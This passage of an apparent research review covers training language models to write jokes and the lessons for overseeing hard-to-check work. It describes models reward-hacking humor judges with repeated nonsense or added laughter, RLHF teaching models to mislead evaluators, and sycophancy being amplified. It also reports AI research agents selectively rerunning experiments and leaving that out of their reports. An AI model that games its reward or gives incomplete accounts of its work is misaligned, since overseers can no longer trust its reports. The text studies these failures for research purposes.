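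Lange's thesis tested several possible explanations for this result. To check that the training code worked, Lange replaced the humor score with a reward for any caption above a minimal length. That reward rose by 26 percent in 500 steps, so the code was able to train the model. Removing the KL penalty or comparing 32 captions at a time instead of eight didn't get the model to change, and filtering out the judge's least confident comparisons didn't help either.

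Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model, finally had an effect. With a rate 100 times higher and the judge as the only source of reward, the average score rose from 0.846 to 1.093. But the model had stopped writing captions. In the runs that collapsed, it gave the same text for all 44 validation cartoons, and the judge scored such text above real captions. Examples included "sorry" repeated 44 times, a string of "myth myth myth", and blank space.

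Lange hoped the surprise-and-relevance reward would act as a safeguard, but it made training less stable. Versions trained on it collapsed at a learning rate ten times lower than the version trained on the judge alone. A language model that has learned to write captions assigns a very low probability to repeated nonsense, so the nonsense scores high on surprise.

To teach the judge to recognize nonsense, Lange added empty strings, repeated words and clutter to its training data, all with a humor score of zero. The judge learned to tell these examples from real captions with 99.9 percent accuracy, yet it still gave the repeated "sorry" a higher score than natural captions. Its accuracy on human-written captions fell from 81.4 to 62.4 percent. A judge can evidently learn to reject one set of bad examples without learning to reject the particular text a model will produce when trained against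 it.

Changing the algorithm didn't help. With PPO, the judge's score peaked 1.9 percent above the starting point after 50 steps and had fallen below it by step 350. One round of DPO improved the combined reward slightly, almost entirely through the surprise-and-relevance part, and further rounds undid the gain. A developer could easily have missed a problem in those later rounds, because the captions looked normal at 0.8, the randomness setting used for evaluation. At 0.7, the model began mixing languages, and at 1.0 its captions became about two and a half times as long.

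### What the human rankings tested

Lange also had 46 participants each rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, for a total of 920 rankings. One caption came from the fine-tuned model, one from a version trained with GRPO on both rewards, and one from the top 10 percent of human entries for that cartoon.

| Source | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.4% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 18.9% | 41.9% |
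| After GRPO | 14.7% | 45.4% |

Participants preferred the human caption to the GRPO caption 78.9 percent of the time. They preferred the fine-tuned model's caption to the GRPO caption 51.8 percent of the time, which could easily be chance. The 920 rankings cover only 20 captions from each source, so different captions might have changed the second result, but probably not the first.

The human study provides little evidence about what happens when a judge's score rises, because the score had barely risen and participants were comparing two nearly identical models. Their rankings confirm that GRPO achieved nothing useful at the low learning rate. At high rates, the output was recognizable as nonsense without a human study. Learning rates in between may be useful. The version trained on the judge alone collapsed at 100 times the original learning rate. At ten times, it might have changed without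 breaking down, but the thesis reports no human ratings for it at that rate.

The judge had preferred the models' captions to human ones about 60 percent of the time. Its results may differ from the participants' because it compared the models' captions with 30 human captions per cartoon, sampled from the test set apparently without regard to quality, while the participants saw only highly rated ones. Most contest entries aren't very good, so the judge's result may be partly correct, in that the models wrote better captions than the typical entrant.

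Lange concludes that the judge rewards incongruity whether or not anything resolves it. The best examples come from a smaller experiment with news headlines in which the model changes one word. In one, "tree" replaces "Florida" in a headline about migration shaping Florida politics. People rated the result 0.4 out of 3, but the headline judge predicted 2.94. In another, a butler brings Donald Trump a comb instead of a Coke. People rated it 2.6, presumably because of the many jokes about Trump's hair, but the headline judge predicted 0.23.

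This explanation is plausible, but the examples come from the 25 largest errors of a judge that was poor in general. It was right on 97.3 percent of its training pairs but only 56.8 percent of new ones, so it had mostly memorized the data. A judge that is nearly guessing will make some large errors of every kind. The models trained against it did learn the hair joke, but they used it indiscriminately. Given a headline about German police averting a terrorist attack, every version replaced "attack" with "toupee", and the judge gave the result a high score.

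### Paying a model for laughter

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tested possible humor rewards for flaws before training on them. Larson wanted a model that could be good-humored during a shared office task, such as sorting a supply closet, without being told to be funny. A second language model played its colleague, who sometimes complained, joked or teased.

One candidate reward measured surprise. It used a language model to predict an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, then converted all the replies into lists of numbers representing their meaning. A reply passed if it was far enough from the ordinary prediction and closer to the twist. The test couldn't distinguish witty replies from nonsense. It passed only 12 of 50 witty replies, and 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled into random order.

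A second filter, which measured how probable the wording was, perfectly separated the shuffled replies from the real ones. But a combined version also rejected some of the witty replies and failed other checks, so Larson abandoned it. Nonsense was fairly easy to block, but much harder to block without also rejecting unusual jokes.

Larson adopted a reward that used another language model as an audience. This second model continued the conversation as the colleague, and the reward was based on the probability that its continuation began with laughter. The model being trained could raise this probability without telling a joke. Adding "Haha!" to the end of its reply raised the logarithm of the probability by 6.36 on average, equivalent to making laughter nearly 600 times as likely. A laughing emoji worked almost as well. "Nice!" had a much smaller effect, so cheerfulness alone didn't explain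 the increase.

The natural fix was to remove laughter from the model's own replies before scoring them, but the colleague's laughter could still inflate the score. If the colleague had laughed earlier, the audience model predicted more laughter whatever the model said next. Larson confirmed this by scoring the same conversations with and without the colleague's laughter. The final version removed laughter from both speakers' messages.

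This closed the loophole for the expressions on the list, so "lol", "hahaha" and six similar additions had almost no effect. Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" weren't on the list and still raised the logarithm by 4.4 to 5.6, while "(laughs)" kept part of its effect. The trained models rarely used the four missing symbols, so these gaps can't explain the training results, but the models might have learned to use them in a longer run.

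### A better total without much more humor

Larson combined the laughter measure with checks for relevance and repetition. The evaluation score for a conversation is

C = F(1 − S)(1 + 0.5T)B

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, S measures self-repetition, and T is the humor component, calculated from the predicted laughter. B is 0 if any reply contains forbidden formatting or Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and 1 otherwise. A model can therefore raise C considerably by staying on topic, repeating itself less and avoiding the forbidden formatting and characters.

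There were three training runs, each starting where the previous one ended. Larson registered targets in advance and compared each resulting model with the original in conversations not used for training. The first run had no target for humor.

| Run | Change in C | Target for C | Change in T | Target for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.0593 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Second | +0.0257 | 0.03 | +0.0032 | 0.015 |
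| Third | +0.0903 | 0.02 | +0.0092 | 0.015 |

C rose in all three runs, but T missed its target in both runs that had one. Humor made up 60 percent of the positive reward weight in the second run, yet it barely changed. When Larson rescored that run's conversations with all laughter removed, the small gain in T fell from 0.0032 to 0.0001.

In the third run, the formula implies that the rise in T contributed only about 0.003 of the 0.0903 gain in C. Part of the rest came from a drop in the number of conversations that scored zero, from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. Anyone who saw only C might think the model had become much funnier.

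The humor component probably did improve a little. Larson repeated the third evaluation with two new sets of 1,000 conversations and found gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086. The three results average about 0.011, with a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 0.005, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. That gain makes predicted laughter about 22 percent more likely. But no panel of people rated the conversations, and a better score from the audience model doesn't show that people would laugh more.

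Larson also tried a scorer trained on New Yorker caption ratings. It could rank new captions, but its rankings of office replies tended to be the opposite of the audience model's, so at least one of the two must have been a poor measure of humor in conversation. The only human check was the researcher's own review, which favored the audience model.

An informal 2025 experiment, which Larson cites as a precedent, shows what can happen without these precautions. The experimenters used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on joke scores from GPT-4.1. When they asked GPT-4.1 only how funny each joke was, Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. They then switched to a detailed rubric that included originality, and Qwen wrote absurd stories, often with a "bonus joke" at the end that GPT-4.1 rewarded. Finally, they asked for a single humor score that took originality into account, and the top jokes included several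 about people cheated by the devil. The reward rose under both of the later prompts, but the experimenters didn't find the top jokes very funny. That is only one opinion, but changing the instructions seems to have changed which of GPT-4.1's preferences Qwen learned to satisfy, without making the jokes much better.

### Imitating the jokes a judge likes

Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring jokes is a milder way to use a judge, because the model learns only from existing jokes and can't drift towards strange text of its own making. For *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra used two larger models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, to write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts in the voices of six characters, such as a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B compared the jokes in pairs. They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the top ten jokes for each prompt.

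They then tried to improve this model in two ways. The first was DPO on 6,000 pairs, each matching one of a prompt's five best jokes with one of its five worst. The second, which they call O-GRPO, trained on all 24 jokes for each prompt and gave more weight to those with better scores. Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the model generated no new jokes during training. The table shows Llama's ratings on 400 new prompts and, where the paper's main text reports them, ratings from a second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B.

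| Version | Rating from Llama | Rating from Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 1128 | 1132 |
| With DPO | 1124 | 1138 |
| With O-GRPO | 1071 | – |

DPO made no clear difference, and O-GRPO made the model worse. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that preference optimization adds little once the training jokes are good and varied, but a weak judge would produce the same result. The judge, Llama, matched the human consensus on 58.3 percent of 60 pairs and individual people's votes only 52.4 percent of the time. If its preferences were close to random among good jokes, the model had little to learn from DPO. O-GRPO was also at a disadvantage because it included the weaker jokes that fine-tuning had left out.

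Fine-tuning seems to have helped a great deal. In Ajayi and Mitra's other comparison, Llama rated their model more than 500 points above an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. But much of this gain may have come from copying larger models, and the judge's selection may have added little. The judge scores of the top ten of 24 jokes average about 0.9 standard deviations above the pool average. At 58.3 percent accuracy, r is about 0.26, so the selected jokes would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation better than the pool average. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the 60 test pairs matched good jokes with other good jokes. Training another copy on ten randomly chosen jokes per prompt would show how much the selection added.

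Ajayi and Mitra also trained their model further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, and its rating fell from 1084 to 653. They suggest that jokes written for the stage work poorly when read, which is possible. Language models also tend to overrate machine-written jokes, so the judge may have rated the model lower because its jokes sounded more human.

### Training that worked

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can make jokes funnier comes from a study of memes. In *From Perception to Punchline*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen to caption popular meme images. They first fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning that consider several ideas for an image before choosing one. They then trained a reward model on pairs of memes and used it to train the captioning model further with GRPO. People scored the results from 0 to 5.

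| Stage | Humor | Readability | Relevance | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.39 | 3.35 | 2.91 | 2.57 |
| After fine-tuning | 2.68 | 3.70 | 3.50 | 2.90 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.83 | 3.67 | 3.55 | 2.79 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for about a third of the total rise in humor. The final score was slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.81 and GPT-4o's 2.70, which is encouraging because the scores came from people, not the reward model. However, Li and colleagues label the result a preview, and their table has no margins of error, so we can't tell whether a gain of 0.15 is due to chance. Originality fell by 0.11, which could be an early sign that the model was settling on a few reliable kinds of caption.

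Li and colleagues' reward model compared memes only with others that used the same image. They argue that people can say which of two captions suits an image better but can't reliably compare jokes about different images. But Lange also compared captions for the same cartoon, so this restriction can't explain why only one of the projects succeeded.

The quality of the judge is a more likely explanation. On each of five test images, Li and colleagues' best reward model had a Kendall's tau of 0.77 or 0.78 with human rankings, so it put almost nine pairs in ten in the right order. Lange's judge ordered fewer than six in ten correctly. The true figure for Li's model may well be lower, because each image had only 10 to 15 memes and five results that close together are surprising for such small sets. The same training method gave much weaker results with other starting models. A reward model based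 on Qwen favored captions that named something visible, such as "coffee" for a panda holding a cup, while the best model favored captions that presented the panda as a tired office worker.

Li and colleagues trained with a KL penalty and proved that, if humor runs from 0 to 1, the average can't fall by more than the square root of half the KL divergence from the starting model. A divergence of 0.02 limits the fall to 0.1, but at a divergence of 2 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The limit holds however bad the reward model is. The same mathematics also caps improvement, so keeping the model very close to its starting point prevents large gains as well as large losses.

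Reinforcement learning also seems to work for choosing captions, where the model's answer can be checked against the crowd's. Vural and colleagues gave a bonus for good reasoning only when the choice was correct, so a model couldn't earn it by explaining a wrong choice well. As evidence that the bonus was meaningful, they report that the choice was correct in over 70 percent of cases when either part of the bonus was above 80 percent of its maximum. But their largest model was correct 76.1 percent of the time overall, so the 70 percent figure is weak evidence without the accuracy for low-scoring reasoning. Tying the bonus to a correct answer is also hard to do for a model that writes captions, because it has no recorded answer to match.

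Best-of-n selection has a better record in competition, though nobody has isolated its effect. Tikhonov and Ivanov used it to share first place in English and Chinese at MWAHAHA. Utsav Arora's team (2026) took a similar approach with BAHAHA, which generated up to 50 jokes in 15 comic styles and came second in Chinese. A smaller model ranked the candidates, but people also helped to choose, so the result can't be attributed to the automatic ranking alone. Castro and colleagues also list reinforcement learning among the entrants' techniques, and no entry was significantly better than their simple baseline. According to Larson's summary, Zhang and colleagues' model trained with a reward model had a lower overall win rate on New Yorker captions than best-of-n selection.

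A small experiment could show how much selection helps. For each headline, voters would compare the joke the judge chose with another picked at random from the same 50. If voters prefer the judge's choice 60 percent of the time, about 200 votes, each on a different headline, would usually be enough to detect the preference. A developer could run a similar test at several points during reinforcement learning, comparing the current model's jokes with the original model's, and stop training when people no longer prefer the current model's jokes.

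## Which lessons hold for other hard-to-check tasks

Developers who train AI to write fiction, software or research plans face some of the same problems as humor researchers, but jokes differ from these outputs in ways that affect how well people can evaluate each kind. The table compares a one-line joke, a two-page short story, a change to a large program, and a plan for a two-year experiment on a new battery.

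| | Joke | Short story | Code change | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fact beyond the audience's reaction? | Hardly any | Few | Yes, whether it works | Yes, whether it would work |
| Can a person judge it quickly? | In seconds | In minutes | Sometimes, but a bug may stay hidden for months | No |
| Does the judge know as much as the author? | Usually | Usually | Often not | Often not |
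| Can the author mislead the judge? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

A search may show that someone else wrote a joke first, but that doesn't settle whether the joke is funny. A contradiction in a story is a mistake whether or not readers notice it. Reviewers can disagree about whether working code is easy to read.

Someone who hears a joke usually has all the information they need to say whether it amused them, unless they don't know a word or a name in it. A code reviewer, by contrast, may have an hour to check a change whose author has studied the program for weeks. The author can hide a bug or not mention that a test failed. A comedian has much less room to deceive, because a joke that makes someone laugh has succeeded with that person, though the comedian could still pass off a stolen joke as new.

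Jokes are therefore easier for people to supervise than expert work, because people can judge them without reading a long document, understanding an unfamiliar subject or finding a concealed error. Success in supervising a joke-writing model would be little evidence that people could supervise expert work. We can learn more from failures on jokes, provided that differences in taste didn't cause them.

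Sakabe and colleagues' three AI judges gave high marks to answers written for a different prompt. People could see the mismatch at once, so a developer should check for the same fault before using such a judge to grade battery research. HaHackathon's low agreement about funniness, however, is almost no guide to how often engineers would agree that a program works.

Even an informative failure in humor research is only a reason to test for the same failure on the new task. Language models may judge code much better than captions, for example, because their developers can train them on programs with known results.

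### Taste and truth

One could object that taste and truth need entirely different methods. A researcher evaluating jokes needs a fair sample of the audience and some account of how its members differ, while one evaluating a battery plan needs people who understand batteries, enough time, and ideally a battery built from the plan to test. A vote can settle which joke most people prefer, but it can't settle whether the plan is safe, because a reviewer who notices that it would produce a flammable gas could be outvoted nine to one.

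The objection applies to collecting and interpreting verdicts, but it matters less for training. A reward model is trained the same way whether raters record tastes or beliefs. If they tend to choose longer outputs, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning can exploit that tendency in both cases.

When a task has a correct answer, developers have another way to find such errors. They can build a few of the proposed batteries and compare the results with the judge's scores, whereas a humor researcher can only ask more people. If a test like this takes little enough time and money to run repeatedly, it can replace the judge.

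*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI researchers, built from Claude Opus 4.8, that try to correct faults in other language models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks measure each fault, so it is possible to check whether a proposed method works. Across ten faults, the best automated methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The automated methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark not used in the search. Comparing the best of them with the work of people on a time limit may overstate the automated methods' advantage, but the gains on new tests are good evidence that they didn't merely exploit the original benchmarks.

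Chen and colleagues chose these faults because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these faults with alignment problems where people must judge the work themselves and may miss errors.

### Short stories

Of the three other tasks, fiction is the closest to humor, and evaluations of it have produced similar results. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories from a Reddit forum where one user posts a writing prompt and others respond with stories. They paired stories written for the same prompt and used upvotes to decide which was better.

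The researchers tried to remove some of the distortions in Reddit votes. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and they excluded pairs whose upvote counts differed by less than 25 percent. The story with more upvotes also had to be the newer one, so it couldn't have won by being visible for longer. Since 65 percent of the winners were longer than the losers, they then dropped pairs until length no longer favored either side. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

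The cleaning seems to have helped more than extra data would have. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting dates reached 65 percent accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction, reached 70 percent and strongly preferred longer stories. Both did worse than the same small model trained on the cleaned data. The comparison somewhat favors the cleaned data, because the researchers had cleaned the test set the same way.

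| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on the story pairs | 78% |
| Model trained to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Model trained to give reasons before answering | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

The best reward model was a fine-tuned Llama with eight billion parameters, so training on this audience's choices added about 20 points over prompting a model of that size. Zhou and colleagues' caption judge also improved far more from fine-tuning than from better prompts. The prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current one might match the trained judges.

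Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories. But their model may have learned from poor reasons, since it was trained to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, which was right on only 70 percent of the pairs. Training a model on explanations by good human editors would help distinguish the two possibilities.

The researchers also tried to find out what readers were rewarding. A simple model that used 32 features, including witty dialogue and warm family relationships, predicted 61.2 percent of the choices, compared with 78 percent for the trained judge. The gap suggests that some of what the judge learned is hard to put into words, although 32 features may be too few.

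The trained judge did much worse when it had to choose between new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst of each set. Forty-six online workers then compared the two, with 10 to 13 workers per pair. They preferred the story the judge had picked as best only 56.4 percent of the time.

That comparison should have been easy. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for best-of-n selection, a judge with 78 percent accuracy would pick a best and worst of 64 that differ in quality by about 3.6 standard deviations. Either the machine-written stories differed little in ways that readers cared about, or the judge was much less accurate on them than on Reddit stories. A developer who published the judge's top pick instead of a random story would gain even less. If a random story falls halfway between the best and the worst on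 the Bradley-Terry scale, readers would prefer the top pick to the random story about 53 percent of the time.

The judge's accuracy ranged from 47 to 67 percent on five other benchmarks, which mostly contain machine-written text and edited drafts. Overall, it was right on 2,463 of 4,736 pairs, or 52 percent. This resembles the failure of Tikhonov and Ivanov's Reddit model on other audiences' jokes. In both cases, the texts changed along with the readers, so either change could explain the failure.

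### Approval without correctness

A reviewer who approves a broken program has made a mistake, unlike a reader who enjoys a weak story. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such mistakes more common. They used tasks with known answers to measure approval and correctness separately.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using a reward model trained either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on general comparisons of chatbots. In the second, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their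 own.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten student programmers then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program.

| | Questions, specialized reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
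| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specialized reward, evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5 percent of questions, which is worse than chance. In a humor experiment, a nine-point rise in human approval would have counted as success, because the researchers would have had no correct answers to check it against.

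Wen and colleagues describe how the trained models' errors became harder to spot. Arguments for wrong answers included invented statistics and were less often self-contradictory. Incorrect programs had fewer clearly separated parts, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its mistake was easy to find.

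The design exaggerates the problem in some respects. Few people can read 3,700 words in three minutes, let alone check an argument against them, so the result applies mainly to hurried evaluators. In the programming task, the model earned nothing extra for handling difficult cases, so there was little reason to expect it to learn to.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original paper's code that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They did not repeat the other experiments, but their findings make the figures in the table poor evidence about ordinary training.

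Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, supports that claim more directly. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Optimizing answers to score well on models of those preferences sometimes made them less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

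A small bias in people's choices can become a large one in a trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how the preference data, the reward and the model's behavior are connected. The basic mechanism is visible in the formula for the best possible outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of an output, R(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half, and raters choose the agreeable answer in 55 percent of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by log(55/45), or about 0.2. If β is 1, the trained model agrees 55 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about e², to 7.4 to 1, and the trained model agrees 88 percent of the time.

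The same calculation applies to jokes. If 55 percent of voters prefer puns and 45 percent don't, a weak penalty can produce a model that writes puns 88 percent of the time. Sycophancy has an additional problem, because some of the users the model agrees with are wrong.

### When the author is an AI researcher

The comparison with jokes is least useful for AI-written research, since reviewers may not know what happened during the work. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, examined such work in detail for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Its researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on a specialized chip. The models had to invent a training technique that matched the gains from a recent human-written paper they had never seen.

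Sol's best result achieved 15 percent of those gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's technique didn't help at all. But both models' reports overstated the results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances at a lucky score.

Fable's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure whether to call this deliberate cheating, but they had to check every result either way. Reporting only the best of ten training runs weakens the evidence, even though a joke is just as funny when it was picked from 50.

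A fluent report can also misinterpret an honest mistake. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Its report presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader would have to know about the limit to see the error.

AI reviewers may miss such problems because they often favor machine-written work. Epoch's November 2026 follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Sakabe and colleagues' judges also rated machine-written jokes at least as highly as the best human ones. Someone could defend that as an unusual taste in jokes, but a preference for worse research is harder to defend.

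More capable judges may not solve the problem of self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Developers should therefore test any new judge, even the strongest model available, on pairs where the human work is known to be better.

### Rubrics as rewards

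A rubric may help a judge by replacing one broad question with several narrow ones. It is probably easier to say whether a battery plan includes a control group than whether the plan is good. Developers can also use a rubric as a training reward. For each of *k* criteria, an LLM judge decides whether the output meets it, and the reward is

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each c is 1 if the judge considers the criterion met and 0 otherwise, and each w is the criterion's weight.

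For jokes, the individual criteria can be almost as subjective as the overall verdict. Neither Ajayi and Mitra's four-part scores nor the detailed rubric used to train Qwen worked well. Rubrics should work better for research and code, where more of the criteria concern facts, but an output that meets many of the criteria can still be useless.

Epoch's tests show how large this problem can be. The rubrics listed what Epoch expects of an employee's work on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the rubric items on average, yet Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models may have met the easier items and missed the most important ones. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required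 judgment.

In the November tests, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, though the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. General benchmark scores were evidently a poor guide to how the two leading models differed on this work. Hong reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

Using an average over criteria as a training reward can teach a model to produce worse outputs. Suppose a battery plan would start a fire but meets the other nine of ten equally weighted criteria. It gets a reward of 0.9, while a safe plan that omits two minor details gets 0.8, so training favors the dangerous plan. The developer can fix this by giving zero reward to any plan that fails the safety criterion. Larson's humor score used a similar rule for forbidden characters.

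A rubric only catches faults the developer thought to include. A rubric for Astra's experiment might have required the report to state its main findings clearly, and the report could have passed. Someone would also have needed to check whether the output limit had cut off the answers.

### Debate

When two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, each has a reason to point out the other's errors, which can save the judge a lot of searching. Suppose a research plan has 40 steps, one of them fatally flawed, and the judge has time to check four. A judge who picks steps at random has a 10 percent chance of looking at the flawed one. If the opposing system identifies it, the judge can spend all the available time on that step.

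The opponent can also object to a sound step, so debate helps only if the reviewer can tell valid objections from false ones. A reviewer who accepts 30 percent of false objections will reject 30 percent of sound plans when each faces one such objection. Debate therefore works only if the truth is easier to defend to that reviewer than a falsehood.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and answers the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments from 2023 and 2024 with human and AI judges. When researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. In the human experiments, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But a consultant who is wrong half the time is unusually unreliable,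 so debate may offer a smaller advantage over an adviser who is usually right.

The latest results with human judges are encouraging, though their accuracy was still modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 participants and more than 40 experiments that used language models as judges. The questions were about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and the design prevented judges from relying on answers they already knew. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.61 percent afterwards (p = 0.028). Weaker AI judges didn't show the same improvement.

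The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.56 to 58.43 percent. The p-value for that rise is 1.0, so it is no evidence of a real effect. The percentages fit 45 and 52 correct answers out of 89, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an eight-point gain.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favorable to AI judges. It concludes that a weaker judge gives more accurate training rewards after seeing a critic's argument about a stronger model's answer. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because judging one proposed answer with a critic's help may be easier than revising a belief after hearing two opposing cases.

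Evidence also suggests that debate becomes less reliable as the supervised system gets stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of oversight methods using debate, the party game Mafia, code with hidden flaws, and simulated war games. For a given gap in Elo ratings between the supervisor and the supervised system, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell for every method as the supervised system grew stronger.

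Debate could help with a few questions about a joke. One debater might show that the joke is copied, explain an unfamiliar reference, or warn that eight-year-olds won't know the word "lax". These arguments would be useful to someone predicting an audience's reaction, but much less useful to someone reporting their own, because explaining a pun rarely makes it funnier. If a debate did change someone's rating, there would be no correct answer to show whether it had cleared up a misunderstanding or just talked the person into a different rating.

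For the same reason, if debate failed to improve ratings of jokes, we would learn little about whether it works on research plans. Humor researchers could run a more informative test by asking judges to predict which caption a crowd preferred. They could withhold the crowd's vote from the judges until the debate was over, then use it to check the predictions.

### Task decomposition

Task decomposition divides a hard question into smaller ones that people or weaker models can answer. Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues in 2018, combines the answers to the easier questions into a training signal for the hard one. A reviewer who couldn't assess the whole battery plan might still be able to check one calculation or confirm that a material is available at the stated price.

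Small error rates can add up when a task has many steps. If a plan has 40 steps and a separate reviewer judges each step with 98 percent accuracy, the chance that all 40 judgments are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. Using three reviewers per step and taking the majority raises this to about 95 percent if the reviewers err independently. Three copies of the same language model probably wouldn't err independently, for the same reasons that limited the simulated panel of joke voters.

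Checking each step also won't reveal a problem in how the steps fit together. In Epoch's October tests, models could produce promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A reviewer who saw only the directions might have approved them.

Debate can leave people with fewer steps to check, because the two sides can narrow their disagreement to a small part of the argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites formal protocols in which a few human judgments are enough to catch a wrong claim. This guarantee depends on the protocols' assumptions, including what the human judges can do, and experiments have to show whether people meet them when the errors are persuasive. In 2024, Wen and colleagues noted that most research on aids for human evaluators, such as decomposition, debate and AI critics, had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

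Decomposition saves little reading with jokes because they are short, but it can still help describe what an audience likes. Tikhonov and Ivanov's 17 features do this, but the researchers still needed human votes to learn how much each should count. Engineers judging a battery plan can instead work out from physics how much a faulty step matters, or build the battery and measure it.
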